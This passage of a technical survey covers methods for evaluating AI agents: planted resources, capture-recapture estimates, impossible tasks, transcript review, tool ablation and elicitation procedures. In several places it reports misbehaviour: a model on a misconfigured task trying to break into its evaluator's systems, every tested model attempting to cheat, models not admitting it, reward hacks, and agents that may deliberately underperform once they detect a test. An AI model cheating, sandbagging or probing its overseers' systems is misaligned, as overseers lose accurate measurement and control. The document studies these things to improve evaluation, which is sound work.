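This kind of discovery is hard to count because there is no fixed set of programs an agent could write. Testers can instead set tasks that none of the supplied tools can complete and see whether the agent writes a program that can.

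### Planting resources and counting the finds

An open-ended search like OpenClaw's shows which resources an agent found, but not what share of those available. If testers plant the resources themselves, they know the total and can calculate that share.

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, did this with a complete solution to the task. In two sets of programming and command-line tasks, they left the solution as a file in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents manage simulated email, notes and calendars, they added a command described in its help text as returning the complete solution. They counted separately how often agents came across the solution and how often agents did anything with it, such as opening or running it. The table gives the range across three models, then the score for one of them, gpt-oss-120b.

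| Test | Came across the solution | Opened or used it | Score without and with the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 78.6–81.2% of runs | 37.1–50.3% | 44.5%, 55.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53.4–98.2% | 5.9–17.4% | 45.9%, 46.9% |
| AppWorld | over 90% | at most 6.3% | 40.5%, 43.1% |

The agents usually saw the solution but didn't use it. Engländer and colleagues attribute this to a lack of "environmental curiosity", meaning the ability to recognise and investigate something unexpected but relevant. Training against cheating might also explain part of it, since a model could avoid a file because it is labelled as the solution. The counts are consistent with both explanations.

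Test conditions strongly affected how often agents used the solution. gpt-oss-120b used it in 11% of Terminal-Bench runs on the low reasoning setting and 37% on the high setting. Adding a file-editing tool to a plain command line improved scores on the programming tasks but made agents less likely to use a solution they had seen. Engländer and colleagues suggest that agents with a dedicated editor start editing straight away and examine their surroundings less. An agent with more listed tools may therefore find fewer unlisted resources, and a test with a full set of tools can miss what the same model would find with only a command line.

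Single runs also understate how often a resource gets used when an agent has several attempts. If *c* of *n* attempts at a task used the solution, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts chosen from them did so is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. The fraction is the chance of choosing only attempts that ignored the solution. If one attempt in ten used it, for example, a random five include that attempt half the time. In AppWorld, the model with the highest rate used the solution in only 6.3% of single attempts, but on 41.5% of tasks at least one of its ten attempts did.

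Planted resources can also help testers estimate the number of real ones. Suppose an agent finds 15 of 20 planted resources and 6 that nobody planted. Its success rate on the planted ones is 75%, so the 6 are perhaps 75% of the real total, which would be 8. This works only if real resources are as easy to find as planted ones. Engländer and colleagues deliberately made their planted resources obvious, so using the success rate on them would make the estimated total too low.

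### Estimating what every search has missed

Evaluators can also estimate the total without planting anything, by using a method called capture-recapture. Ecologists use it to count animals by marking the ones they catch, releasing them and seeing how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. Software inspectors use it to estimate how many faults remain after two people have checked a program separately. Evaluators can apply it to two searches of an agent's environment.

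Suppose the first search finds *n₁* = 12 resources, the second finds *n₂* = 10, and *m* = 6 appear in both. The second search found half of the first search's twelve. If the searches were independent and every resource was equally easy to find, the second search should also have found about half of all the resources, so its ten finds suggest a total of 20. In symbols,

*N̂* = *n₁n₂* / *m* = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20.

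The two searches found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different resources, so about four of the estimated 20 remain to be found. The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. An overlap of five would have given a total of 24, and an overlap of seven would have given about 17.

A more serious problem is that some resources are easier to find than others. Both searches tend to find the same easy ones, and the large overlap makes it look as though few remain. Suppose there are 40 resources, 10 easy to find and 30 hard. The first search finds 8 easy ones and 4 hard ones, and the second finds 7 easy ones and 3 hard ones. If the searches are independent within each group, the expected overlap is 10 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 5.6 easy resources plus 30 × (4/30) × (3/30) = 0.4 hard ones, or 6 in total. The counts are again 12, 10 and 6, so the formula still gives 20, although there are 40 resources.

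The size of the error depends on how closely the two searches agree about what is easy. Let *a* and *b* be the average chances that the first and second search find a resource, and let *c* be the covariance between those chances, which is positive when the resources that are easy for one search are also easy for the other. The expected overlap is *N*(*ab* + *c*), so the estimate comes out near

*N* × *ab* / (*ab* + *c*).

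In the example, *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.25, so *ab* is 0.075. The covariance is also 0.075, which is why the estimate is half the true total.

Two runs of the same model probably have a large *c*, because they share habits and blind spots. Pairing a model with a human expert, or with a model from another developer, should lower it. But if the two searchers look in different places, such as one in the files and the other on the network, *c* can be negative and the estimate too high. No pairing reveals a resource that neither searcher could recognise. When the searchers are alike, it is safest to treat the estimate as a minimum.

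Anthropic had a similar problem when it searched its own records for incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the July review missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff came across these transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluator, and found a fourth incident in them. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

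If the earlier finds count as one search and the wide scan as another, the formula gives a total of 4 × 4 / 4 = 4, with none left to find. But the two searches weren't independent, because both relied on AI to look through transcripts. Serious break-ins also tend to leave many traces, so they are easier to find. The result is better evidence about severe incidents than about mild ones.

### Setting tasks that have no proper solution

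Testers can also make a second version of each task that lacks something essential to the intended solution. If an agent still gets the answer in, say, 10% of these versions, it must have guessed or used something the testers overlooked.

The comparison also limits how much shortcuts could have added to the first score. An agent on an impossible task can spend its whole budget looking for shortcuts, while an agent on the original task can also follow the proper route. If following the proper route only takes effort away from the search for shortcuts, at most ten of the sixty percentage points came from shortcuts. That assumption can fail if the agent finds something along the proper route that makes a shortcut easier, such as a password.

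AISI once ran the unsolvable half of this comparison by accident. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which AISI published on 21 July 2026, describes a cyber test that AISI had misconfigured and that nobody could solve. The model was given a simulated target, but it reached an outside service and tried unsuccessfully to get into AISI's evaluation systems. A solvable version of the task might never have prompted this search, so results from impossible tasks show what agents try when they are stuck but probably overstate how often they try it on ordinary tasks.

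### Reading transcripts

Most of these methods require someone to examine what the agent did. A transcript contains the instructions, the model's comments, every tool call and every result, and can run to dozens of pages.

AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts from the hacking exercises, in which nine models each attempted each of 71 tasks ten times. Staff first read a sample of failed attempts. They then measured overall properties of the transcripts, such as length and how often each tool appeared, and finally used keywords and a second language model to search for particular features.

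The measurements revealed repeated refusals that the scores had not shown. About 30% of one model's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were refusals, which it typically entered through the tool for submitting answers. It called that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. A tester counting the resources this model found would have recorded almost none for those runs, but the model had hardly looked for any. AISI's second language model read the comments one at a time and never saw the tool calls, so it would have missed a model that used something it had found without mentioning it.

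The July analysis used a more capable monitor to check each whole attempt for cheating, which AISI defines as taking a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. Every model in the analysis tried to cheat at least sometimes, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less often. AISI attributes the differences between models partly to how developers trained them.

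AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because the monitor misses some cases. It tested the monitor on examples of cheating that staff had identified by hand, a method much like planting resources. If a monitor caught 80% of such examples and raised no false alarms, a detected rate of 14.1% would suggest a true rate of 17.6%. That estimate would still be too low if the cheating that staff found was also the easiest kind for the monitor to detect.

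When asked, the models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. Testers therefore need to check what the models did, and they need a large number of transcripts to find rare events. The six runs in Anthropic's July review were about one in 23,500. At that rate, a tester with a thousand runs would have roughly a 4% chance of seeing one.

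### What an unlisted resource does to a score

An agent that finds an unlisted resource may get the answer without the skill the test is supposed to measure. The planted solutions raised gpt-oss-120b's Terminal-Bench score by 11.4 percentage points without making the model any better at the tasks. The gain would have been larger if the model had used the solution every time it saw one.

AISI reads transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations to check that cheating has not inflated the results, and to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating remains in them. Once testers find a shortcut, they still have to decide how to score it. Suppose an agent succeeds in 50 of 100 attempts, and 10 of those successes used a shortcut. Counting all the successes gives 50%, treating the shortcuts as failures gives 40%, and discarding those ten attempts gives 40 out of 90, or 44%.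 The agent might have solved anywhere from none to all ten of those tasks without the shortcut, so the evidence supports a range from 40% to 50% rather than a single figure.

Unlisted resources can also lower a score. In the runs that Anthropic reviewed in July, the models were supposed to retrieve secret information from a simulated network. The real organisations' systems didn't hold it, so the time the models spent there didn't help them find it. Information about the test can also lower a score, because an agent that works out that it is being evaluated, as OpenClaw did, might deliberately underperform. AISI warns that removing every identifying detail may not prevent this, because an unusually empty environment is also a sign of a test.

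How much a shortcut matters depends on the claim the score is meant to support. If an agent finds the answer to a reverse-engineering task elsewhere, that run is no evidence that the model can reverse-engineer a program. But it may be the most informative run in the set about whether an agent with these tools could get hold of something its operators meant to protect. Testers who delete such runs to correct a score should therefore still report them separately.

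## Separating what the tools add from what the model can already do

A transcript shows that an agent called a tool, but not whether it needed to. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to name the material of a glove in a photograph. The agent wrote and ran a short program, then answered. The program only displayed the same photograph again, and a model with no tools got the answer right on the first try.

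Researchers usually measure what a tool contributes by ablation, which means running the same tasks without the tool. The model, instructions, step limit and scaffold must stay the same, since a better scaffold, for example, can raise scores by itself. The SCAN-MCP analysts did a simple ablation by calling only the last tool in each chain, and they saw no harmful effect.

### When two tools add more than their separate gains

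Suppose an agent solves 10% of a set of tasks with neither a browser nor a tool for running code. It solves 15% with only the browser, 25% with only the code tool and 60% with both. The browser alone adds 5 points and the code tool alone adds 15, so if the gains simply added up, the agent would solve 30% with both. The other 30 points come from the combination. This extra amount is the interaction of the two tools:

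p(both) − p(first) − p(second) + p(neither) = 60 − 15 − 25 + 10 = 30.

The last term adds back the starting 10%, because the two subtractions remove it twice. Of the 50 points the agent gained from tools, 30 came from combining them, and testers who tried each tool separately would have missed those 30.

The example also shows why "the contribution of the browser" is ambiguous. Adding the browser to an agent with no tools gains 5 points, but removing it from an agent with both loses 35. A Shapley value, a measure from game theory, averages a tool's contribution over every order in which testers could add the tools. Here it gives the browser 20 points and the code tool 30. These values add up to the full 50-point gain, but they split the interaction equally between the tools, so a reader can't detect it from the values alone. *AgentSHAP* (2025) applies this method to agents, but it scores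 how closely a response resembles the one the agent gives with all its tools, not whether the task succeeded. A tool that reliably led the agent to the same wrong answer could therefore get a high score.

If luck plays no part and an extra tool never makes the agent fail, each task that needs both tools adds one to the interaction, and each task that either tool could solve alone subtracts one. In the example with 100 tasks, the browser alone adds only five, so at most five tasks can be of the second kind, and between 30 and 35 tasks need both tools. An interaction of zero might mean that no task needs both tools, or that the two kinds of task cancel out.

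Interactions are also hard to measure precisely, because the errors in four success rates add up. With 100 independent attempts in each of the four set-ups, the 95% interval around the 30 points runs from about 14 to 46. Comparing the same tasks across set-ups reduces this error. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) ran each task three times per set-up, averaged the results and took the difference for each task, so that differences in task difficulty didn't add noise to the comparison.

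### Eight tools in six configurations

Every extra tool doubles the number of possible configurations, so two tools have four and eight have 256. Testing all 256 with 100 attempts each would take 25,600 runs.

Software testers have the same problem with programs that must work on many combinations of equipment. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives an example with 72 possible platforms, where ten tests are enough to try every pair of components together. Such a set of tests is called a covering array. For tools that are either on or off, it must include all four settings of every pair: both on, both off, and each on alone.

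Eight tools need only six configurations, and *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) describes how to construct them. Every tool is off in the first configuration. Each tool is on in three of the other five, and no two tools are on in the same three.

| Configuration | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
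| 2 | on | on | on | on | – | – | – | – |
| 3 | on | on | – | – | on | on | on | – |
| 4 | – | – | on | on | on | on | – | on |
| 5 | on | – | on | – | on | – | on | on |
| 6 | – | on | – | on | – | on | on | on |

This works because each tool is on in three of the last five configurations. Three plus three is more than five, so any two tools must be on together at least once. No two tools are on in the same three configurations, so each is also on at least once without the other. Both are off in the first configuration. There are ten ways to choose three configurations from five, so the same six configurations could handle up to ten tools.

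Suppose the agent does far better in configuration 2 than in the other five. No single tool can explain this, because each tool in configuration 2 is also on in two others. Four of its six pairs of tools also occur together in other configurations, which leaves A with D and B with C as possible explanations, unless the improvement needs three or more tools.

Testers can't tell from the array how much the pair adds. To calculate the interaction of A and D, they need four configurations that differ only in those two tools, but in the array the other tools change too. A baseline, eight separate effects and 28 pair effects make 37 unknown numbers, and six results can't determine them. To measure the interaction, the testers would have to run the three missing combinations of A and D with B and C on and E to H off.

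Testing every pair of tools may also not be enough. In a NASA database system that Kuhn and colleagues cite, 67% of failures depended on a single setting and 93% on at most two. They warn that testing only pairs may still miss 10% to 40% of bugs or more. These figures come from ordinary software, and agents may depend on larger combinations. The office assistant that leaked salary figures needed to read a file, find an address and send an email. If those tools were A, D and H, no configuration in the table would include all three. Lawrence and colleagues list twelve configurations as the minimum for covering every group of three among eight tools. A run with every tool on, which the array lacks, is also worth adding. A conventional program usually gives the same result every time, but an agent may succeed only occasionally, so each configuration needs many attempts.

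### Code that replaces a missing tool

Ablating a tool shows what it adds only if the agent also loses the ability the tool provided. An agent that can run code often writes a substitute. Most file tools in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, duplicate standard commands, so an agent without the search tool can run *grep* instead.

Yang and colleagues tested how much such removals matter. They ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on 93 computing problems and 100 changes to existing software. Each agent worked with its usual tools, then with a command line but no file-editing tools, and then with a single tool for running code. For each agent and type of task, the success rates in the three set-ups were within three percentage points of each other. Costs varied more, and on the computing problems Claude Code was about 25% cheaper with the single code tool than with the command line. Because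 all three set-ups included a way to run code, these results don't show that tools add little to a coding agent.

Codex had no switch for turning off its editing tool, so Yang and colleagues told the model not to use it and checked the logs of one round of software tasks. They found seven uses in the command-line set-up and four in the code-only one, compared with 344 with the usual tools. The check counted only calls to the editing tool, so it would miss the same edits made with a command.

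Two tools that can replace each other cause a different error, because each looks useless when testers remove only that one. Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, tested agents on business software tasks such as ordering equipment and updating records. On 330 tasks in ServiceNow, a platform for managing a company's IT, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 72.4% of the time with only a browser, 73.6% with only a command line and 72.1% with both. Removing either tool doesn't lower the score, but with neither, the agent couldn't have changed any records. If the score with neither is zero, the interaction is about −74 points. It has to be strongly negative, because each tool alone adds more than 70 points and the score can't exceed 100%.

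The command line couldn't replace the browser for every task. Ten tasks required an administrator to act as another user. The command-line agent found what looked like the right address and the server reported success, but nothing changed because the setting depends on cookies in the browser. The agent failed all ten, while the browser agent needed two clicks. A program could copy the cookies, but no agent worked this out. A more capable model might, and then it could act as another user even without the browser.

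The command-line agent solved 55 tasks that the browser agent failed, and the browser agent solved 51 that the command-line agent failed. Some of this difference is luck, so we can't assume that each of these tasks needs a particular tool. If each of the 330 tasks had a 73% chance of success, two runs of the *same* agent would each solve about 65 tasks that the other failed (330 × 0.73 × 0.27). Luck probably explains less than this because real tasks vary in difficulty. Repeating each agent's run would show how much less.

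### Which problems the tools made solvable

Since equal averages can hide different solved problems, Guo and colleagues compared the sets directly. They studied Thyme and DeepEyesV2, two open models that answer questions about images and can write programs to edit a picture or do calculations. They used five settings:

- the agent with its tools;
- the same agent with an instruction not to write code;
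- a separate model, trained on material from the same source but without tool calls;
- the agent with its tool calls kept and the results blanked out;
- the agent with the results kept and the calls removed.

Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2% were also solved by at least one of two tool-free models. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%. These figures are generous to the tool-free side because either model's success counts. If only the same agent without tools counts, they fall to about 85% for DeepEyesV2 and 91% for Thyme, calculated from the paper's results on the 15 individual benchmarks. The tools mattered more on some benchmarks. On MathVision, which tests mathematical reasoning about images, 25.7% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools were solved by neither tool-free model.

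Using tools also introduced errors. Of the questions on which DeepEyesV2 called a tool, it answered 9.3% correctly only with tools and 9.4% correctly only without them. For Thyme, the figures were 4.5% and 4.0%. Because these gains and losses nearly cancelled out, removing the tools hardly changed many of the average scores.

Some settings removed either the call or its result from each tool use. On chart questions, DeepEyesV2 matched the full agent's pattern of right and wrong answers 90.8% of the time with the calls but blank results, and 85.8% of the time with the results but not the calls. Surprisingly, writing the program may have helped this model more than reading the output did. For Thyme, the difference was small and in the opposite direction.

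These findings probably don't apply to tasks that require action. The picture already contains most of what the model needs to answer a question about it, so careful reasoning can often replace a tool, but a model can't send an email without one. Both agents are also small compared with the leading models. A stronger model might need tools for fewer questions, but it might also use them better on the hard ones, so it isn't clear whether the overlap would grow or shrink.

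### Tools written by people and by models

For web agents, the value of a tool depends partly on who wrote it. In *The Tool Illusion*, Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested five models in three scaffolds, with and without extra tools. Even without the extra tools, the agents could click and type on web pages. The table shows how many percentage points the tools added on WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of realistic websites.

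| Model using the tools | Tools written by people | Tools written by GPT-5-mini | Tools written by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +13.4 | −2.0 | −1.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | +19.6 | −0.2 | +1.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +16.5 | +2.1 | −2.4 |
| Mistral Large 3.1 | +14.6 | +4.9 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | +12.4 | +4.2 | +2.1 |

The tools written by people helped every model, but those written by a model consistently helped only models clearly weaker than the one that wrote them. Lou and colleagues explain this as a transfer of skill, in which a model-written tool stores a routine its writer could already carry out and so helps a model that couldn't do it alone. To test this, they had GPT-5 write new tools for an online shop's administration site. GPT-5-nano's success rate rose from 9.9% to 17.6%, while GPT-5's rose only from 43.4% to 44.5%.

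The columns differ in scaffold as well as in who wrote the tools. The human-written set averaged 437 tools per website and connected directly to the sites' own systems, whereas GPT-5-mini's averaged eight and mostly automated clicking. The first column's advantage could come from wider coverage or better connections.

The pattern may well hold for newer models, since it concerns how strong the model using a tool is relative to the model that wrote it. But it applies to tools that are shortcuts for things the agent could already do. If a strong model had no other way to send email, a mail tool written by a weak model would still give it a new ability. Testing a weak model without tools written by a stronger one could also understate what the weak model can do.

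### When extra tools lower the score

A new tool can make an agent perform worse, even though it can't remove anything the agent could already do. *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 361 tasks in desktop software, such as copying a column into a new spreadsheet. At each step, an agent could use the mouse and keyboard or call a tool. There were 158 tools in total, but the scaffold normally showed the agent only those relevant to the program in use.

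On average, tools helped. With a limit of 15 steps, they raised the success rate of OpenAI's o3 from 8.3% to 20.4%. Saving steps can't explain the whole gain, since o3 without tools reached only 12.8% with 50 steps. Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger agent on these tasks, gained less from tools. With a limit of 50 steps, its success rate rose from 40.1% to 43.3%. The gains might be smaller on unfamiliar tasks, because some of the tools began as programs that o3 wrote to solve the benchmark's own tasks. Reviewers did remove tools that suited only one task.

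Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate fell from 20.5% to 15.5% when Jia and colleagues showed it all 158 tools at once instead of a shorter list, though this was still about double the 7.4% it managed with no tools. They think the long list of descriptions made the model less inclined to use tools. Shuffling the shorter list raised the score from 20.5% to 22.7%. Even with shorter lists, Qwen2.5-VL did slightly worse than it did without tools on tasks where tools should have saved effort. With a 50-step limit, its success rate fell from 12.3% to 11.7%, and its average number of steps rose from 30.6 to 38.6. The 0.6-point drop could easily be chance, but the eight extra steps suggest that the tools hindered the model.

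Comparing tasks on which an agent used many tools with tasks on which it used few cannot show whether the tools caused this kind of harm. In the scaffold with GPT-5-mini's tools, Lou and colleagues found a success rate of 56.3% on tasks where agents used no tools and 32.1% where they used two or more. The tools may have lowered the success rate, or harder tasks may call for more tools. Only an ablation on the same tasks can separate the two explanations.

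The 158-tool result comes from a single 2025 model, and newer models may cope better with long tool lists. The ServiceNow tests give some evidence that stronger models choose better between tools. When Sonnet 4.6 had both a browser and a command line, it used the browser for 82% of its calls, although its instructions favoured the command line for working with data. It often ran out of turns while filtering lists by hand, which the command-line agent did in a few calls. Bechard and colleagues also tested the stronger Opus 4.6, which scored 77.6% with the browser, 79.1% with the command line and 83.0% with both. The gain of about four points over the command line alone is small and may partly reflect chance. If it is real, Opus benefited from a second tool that Sonnet did not need, and an ablation on the weaker model would have missed this.

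## Drawing out an agent's full performance

An agent with the right tools may still stop to ask permission when no user is there to answer, or submit a first draft with most of its token budget unused. Anyone who used the model seriously for a month would find ways around such problems. Testers have to find these workarounds first, and they need rules for doing so, because they could miss a danger if they leave a problem unfixed or inflate the score if their fix helps the agent too much.

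### METR's procedure

METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines aim to estimate the score a model could reach with a moderate amount of further work, without making testers do all of that work. METR gives several reasons to go beyond testing the model as it is. An employee or a thief could train it further, and if the public can use it, some users will find better prompts and tools than the testers did. A developer might also have adjusted the model to fail these particular tasks while keeping the underlying ability, which is harder to hide when testers actively try to improve the score.

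The agent first gets basic training in following instructions, using tools and pursuing a goal over many steps. Testers give it the best scaffold and tools available. At a minimum, these let it reason in writing before it acts, run commands and see their output, and keep track of tasks too long for its context window. If the model or scaffold has several versions, testers use the one that performs best.

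Next, the testers run the agent on a development set, a group of tasks that they may study and practise on freely. They look for the commonest causes of failure, fix what they can and run the agent again. They can stop when no spurious failures remain and they have dealt with every other major type, or with the five biggest causes if new ones keep appearing. How they treat a failure depends on its class:

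| Class | How to recognise it | Example | What happens on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A small fix works on nearly all tasks | A bug cuts off part of the instructions | Testers repair it or count the run as a success |
| Real | There is no obvious fix | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | It stays a failure |
| Trade-off | An easy fix for this task might cause trouble on others | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Testers treat it as spurious, or try to fix it on the development set and accept what remains |

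Refusals are spurious failures under METR's rules, since a little training usually removes them. Doing half a task and suggesting that somebody else finish it is also spurious. An attentive person without special expertise should be able to spot a spurious failure, and the errors it causes should mostly be in the same direction. For example, a model that always expects tasks to be easier than they are has a spurious failure, but one that sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many tokens tasks need has a real one. The name "real" is slightly misleading, because METR also includes failures that a better scaffold would fix, if building that scaffold would take a lot of work.

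### One set of runs, three scores

Suppose an agent attempts 100 test tasks once each. It succeeds on 40, fails on 15 for spurious reasons and fails on the other 45 for real ones. The testers fix the causes of the 15 spurious failures and rerun those tasks, and the agent succeeds on 9. Its score is 40% if they keep the original results, 49% if they use the new ones and 55% if they count all 15 spurious failures as successes.

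METR's guidelines permit either of the last two. The 49% is a better estimate of the repaired agent's performance, because six of the repaired runs still failed. Counting all 15 as successes avoids the reruns, and overestimating a dangerous capability is at least safer than underestimating it.

Reruns can inflate a score if the testers rerun failures that weren't spurious. Suppose the 15 failures had been ordinary bad luck on tasks the agent solves 40% of the time. Rerunning them with nothing repaired would produce about six more successes and raise the score from 40% to 46%. Rerunning a spurious failure doesn't create this problem, because the agent never had a fair attempt the first time.

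METR worries more about scores that are too low than scores that are too high. An outside reviewer should be able to read the transcript of every failed run, see why it failed and confirm that the testers were right to leave it as a failure. The rules are stricter for suspicious successes, because a developer who wants a low score has an incentive to dismiss them. Testers may change and rerun a task with a suspicious success only if there is a clear bug, or if people who try the task again find it much easier than before.

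The testers then check for red flags. If their exclusions and reruns lower the total, someone may be gaming the evaluation. A much better score on the development set than on the test set suggests that the agent has been fitted too closely to the practice tasks. Many failures on easy tasks point to poor elicitation, and a success on a very hard one may have been a lucky guess. Widely varying scores on repeated runs of one task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, would also need explaining. METR suggests trying the whole procedure on a familiar model to see whether it gives a sensible result.

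At the end, the testers write a report and sign an attestation that they know of no easy way to improve the agent's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they added is large enough. The first declaration covers only what the testers know. METR accepts that another team might try 100 strategies and find a large improvement within a week.

METR called these recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet run a full evaluation under these rules or tested experimentally whether the classes of failure behave as described.

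### METR's current practice

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first try a new model on a small development set to choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. They then run each task in a larger test set six times independently, for about 1,000 runs in all. Afterwards they check whether the agent had enough tokens and look for reward hacks, in which an agent earns credit without doing the task properly. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and several people review them. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

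Some of the evidence now comes from the developer. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how, when METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" meant to show that the results weren't misleading. METR also had an AI review the model's reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and it turned up many cases of cheating. Outside evaluators need this sort of cooperation because they can't tell from a score alone what a developer trained the model to do or avoid.

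### Baselines, pilot studies and leaked data

METR's rules mainly cover which failures not to count against the agent. The checklist behind UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* treats elicitation more like an experiment to test whether a particular change made a difference.

To tell whether a change improves an agent's performance, testers need a baseline, the score without the change. If an agent with a new prompt solves 49% of its tasks, they can't credit the prompt until they have run the old one with the same tools and token budget. The protocol also calls for a pilot study. A few early runs can expose a broken scoring program before anyone pays for a thousand, and they give a first idea of how much scores vary. Researchers choose the type of analysis they will do, and report both what worked and what didn't, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures.

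Data leakage happens when information about the test tasks gets into the tuning. Suppose testers try 20 prompts on 50 tasks, and the agent has a 40% chance of solving each task whichever prompt it gets. If the results vary independently, the best of the 20 prompts will score about 53% by luck alone. On fresh tasks that prompt would score about 40%, so reporting the 53% would overstate the agent's ability.

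*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, builds on the UK protocol. It lists tuning on the data used for the reported score among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and recommends splitting the tasks into separate sets. Testers explore with two to five tasks, tune on 70–80% and keep 20–30% for the final score. Agent evaluations are formally outside the paper's scope, but it describes many of its practices as applicable to them.

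This is nearly the reverse of METR's small development set and larger test set. A large tuning set makes sense if the testers plan to try many prompts and settings. But with 100 tasks, it would leave perhaps 25 for the final score, and a 40% score on 25 tasks has a 95% margin of error of about 19 points either way. Agent tasks are expensive to build, so there are seldom enough for both tuning and scoring. NAAIMES calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of tasks usually matters more.

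### How much there is to gain

METR tried to measure the gains from elicitation in a 2024 experiment, using 195 fairly easy agent tasks. Before OpenAI trained GPT-4 to follow instructions, the model succeeded on 5% of them in a simple scaffold. The June 2023 release succeeded on 30% in the same scaffold. METR then put considerable effort into better prompts, more tools and a second model that picked the best of eight proposed actions at each step. This raised the score to 38%, but the increase could have been due to chance.

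OpenAI's training therefore improved performance far more than METR's scaffold did, and by about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. The comparison probably overstates the effect of training a little, because METR spent only a day or two prompting the raw model. METR may also have underestimated the gains from scaffolding, because it could train GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simple one with the same model.

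A cybersecurity project called Naptime found a much larger gain from a new scaffold in 2024. GPT-4 Turbo had exploited only 5% of the memory flaws of one kind in a standard test, but with Naptime's scaffold it exploited 71% at the first attempt (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*). METR was looking for improvements across twelve families of tasks, from web servers to estimation puzzles, while Naptime concentrated on one kind of problem. Specialised scaffolds may help far more than general ones. Dangerous-capability evaluations that use general scaffolds could therefore underestimate what attackers can do, since attackers also specialise.

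Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing such gains, because an agent that already scores 95% can't gain more than five. Researchers sometimes instead estimate how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement without the new technique. UK AISI cites estimates that elicitation can improve performance as much as multiplying training compute by five to twenty. The conversion depends on the benchmark and on how quickly scores on it rise with compute, so the range can't be applied directly to a new set of tools.

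### Simple and commercial scaffolds in 2026

Newer models need less help with the basics, which might be expected to make the scaffold matter less. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested this on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks that involve browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Five models used three scaffolds:

- ReAct, a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting;
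- a trio of roles, in which a planner divides up the task, an actor carries out the steps and a rater reviews them;
- a two-stage scaffold that writes a complete plan before it uses any tools.

On the harder of two levels, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the trio. This 28-point gap, the main result, excludes runs that an error in Anthropic's interface spoiled. Counting those runs as failures halves the gap to 14 points.

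The tools differed too. ReAct had an interactive browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Those two scaffolds helped Opus about equally, so the tools may explain as much of its gap as the loop does. Comparing the two scaffolds with identical tools avoids this problem, and in that comparison the loop clearly mattered for some models. On the harder level, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.0% when it planned first and 75.2% with the trio. On the easier level, GPT-5.5 scored about the same with both, at 84.9% and 84.3%.

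Before collecting the data, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. Among the three Claude models, this held on the easier tasks, where the gaps between the best and worst scaffold were 25, 13 and 3 points from the weakest model to the strongest. It did not hold on the harder tasks, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. However, all the models ran with extended reasoning switched off, and a model that reasons at length may do some of the planning that a scaffold would otherwise impose.

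None of these was a commercial product. METR (2026) compared its own general scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models. It compared them by time horizon, which is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes with a 50% success rate. METR repeatedly resampled its results to see how often each commercial scaffold came out ahead. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, nearly a tie. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Triframe is a METR scaffold that generates several possible actions and executes the highest-rated one.

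METR found a few technical explanations. Its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces, so METR rescored those runs. METR also gave Claude Code four times as many tokens, but this barely changed the estimate. Some of the remaining problems came from behaviors that suit a product with a human user. GPT-5 in Codex would end a run by offering to do more, although there was no user to respond. Opus in Claude Code sometimes kept following its to-do list after the plan had turned out badly.

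So a well-known product isn't necessarily the strongest scaffold for a test. Both comparisons suggest that testers should use the development set to choose between at least two scaffolds. Choosing on the test set would let luck inflate the score, as it did with the 20 prompts.

### Bounding people and bounding the model

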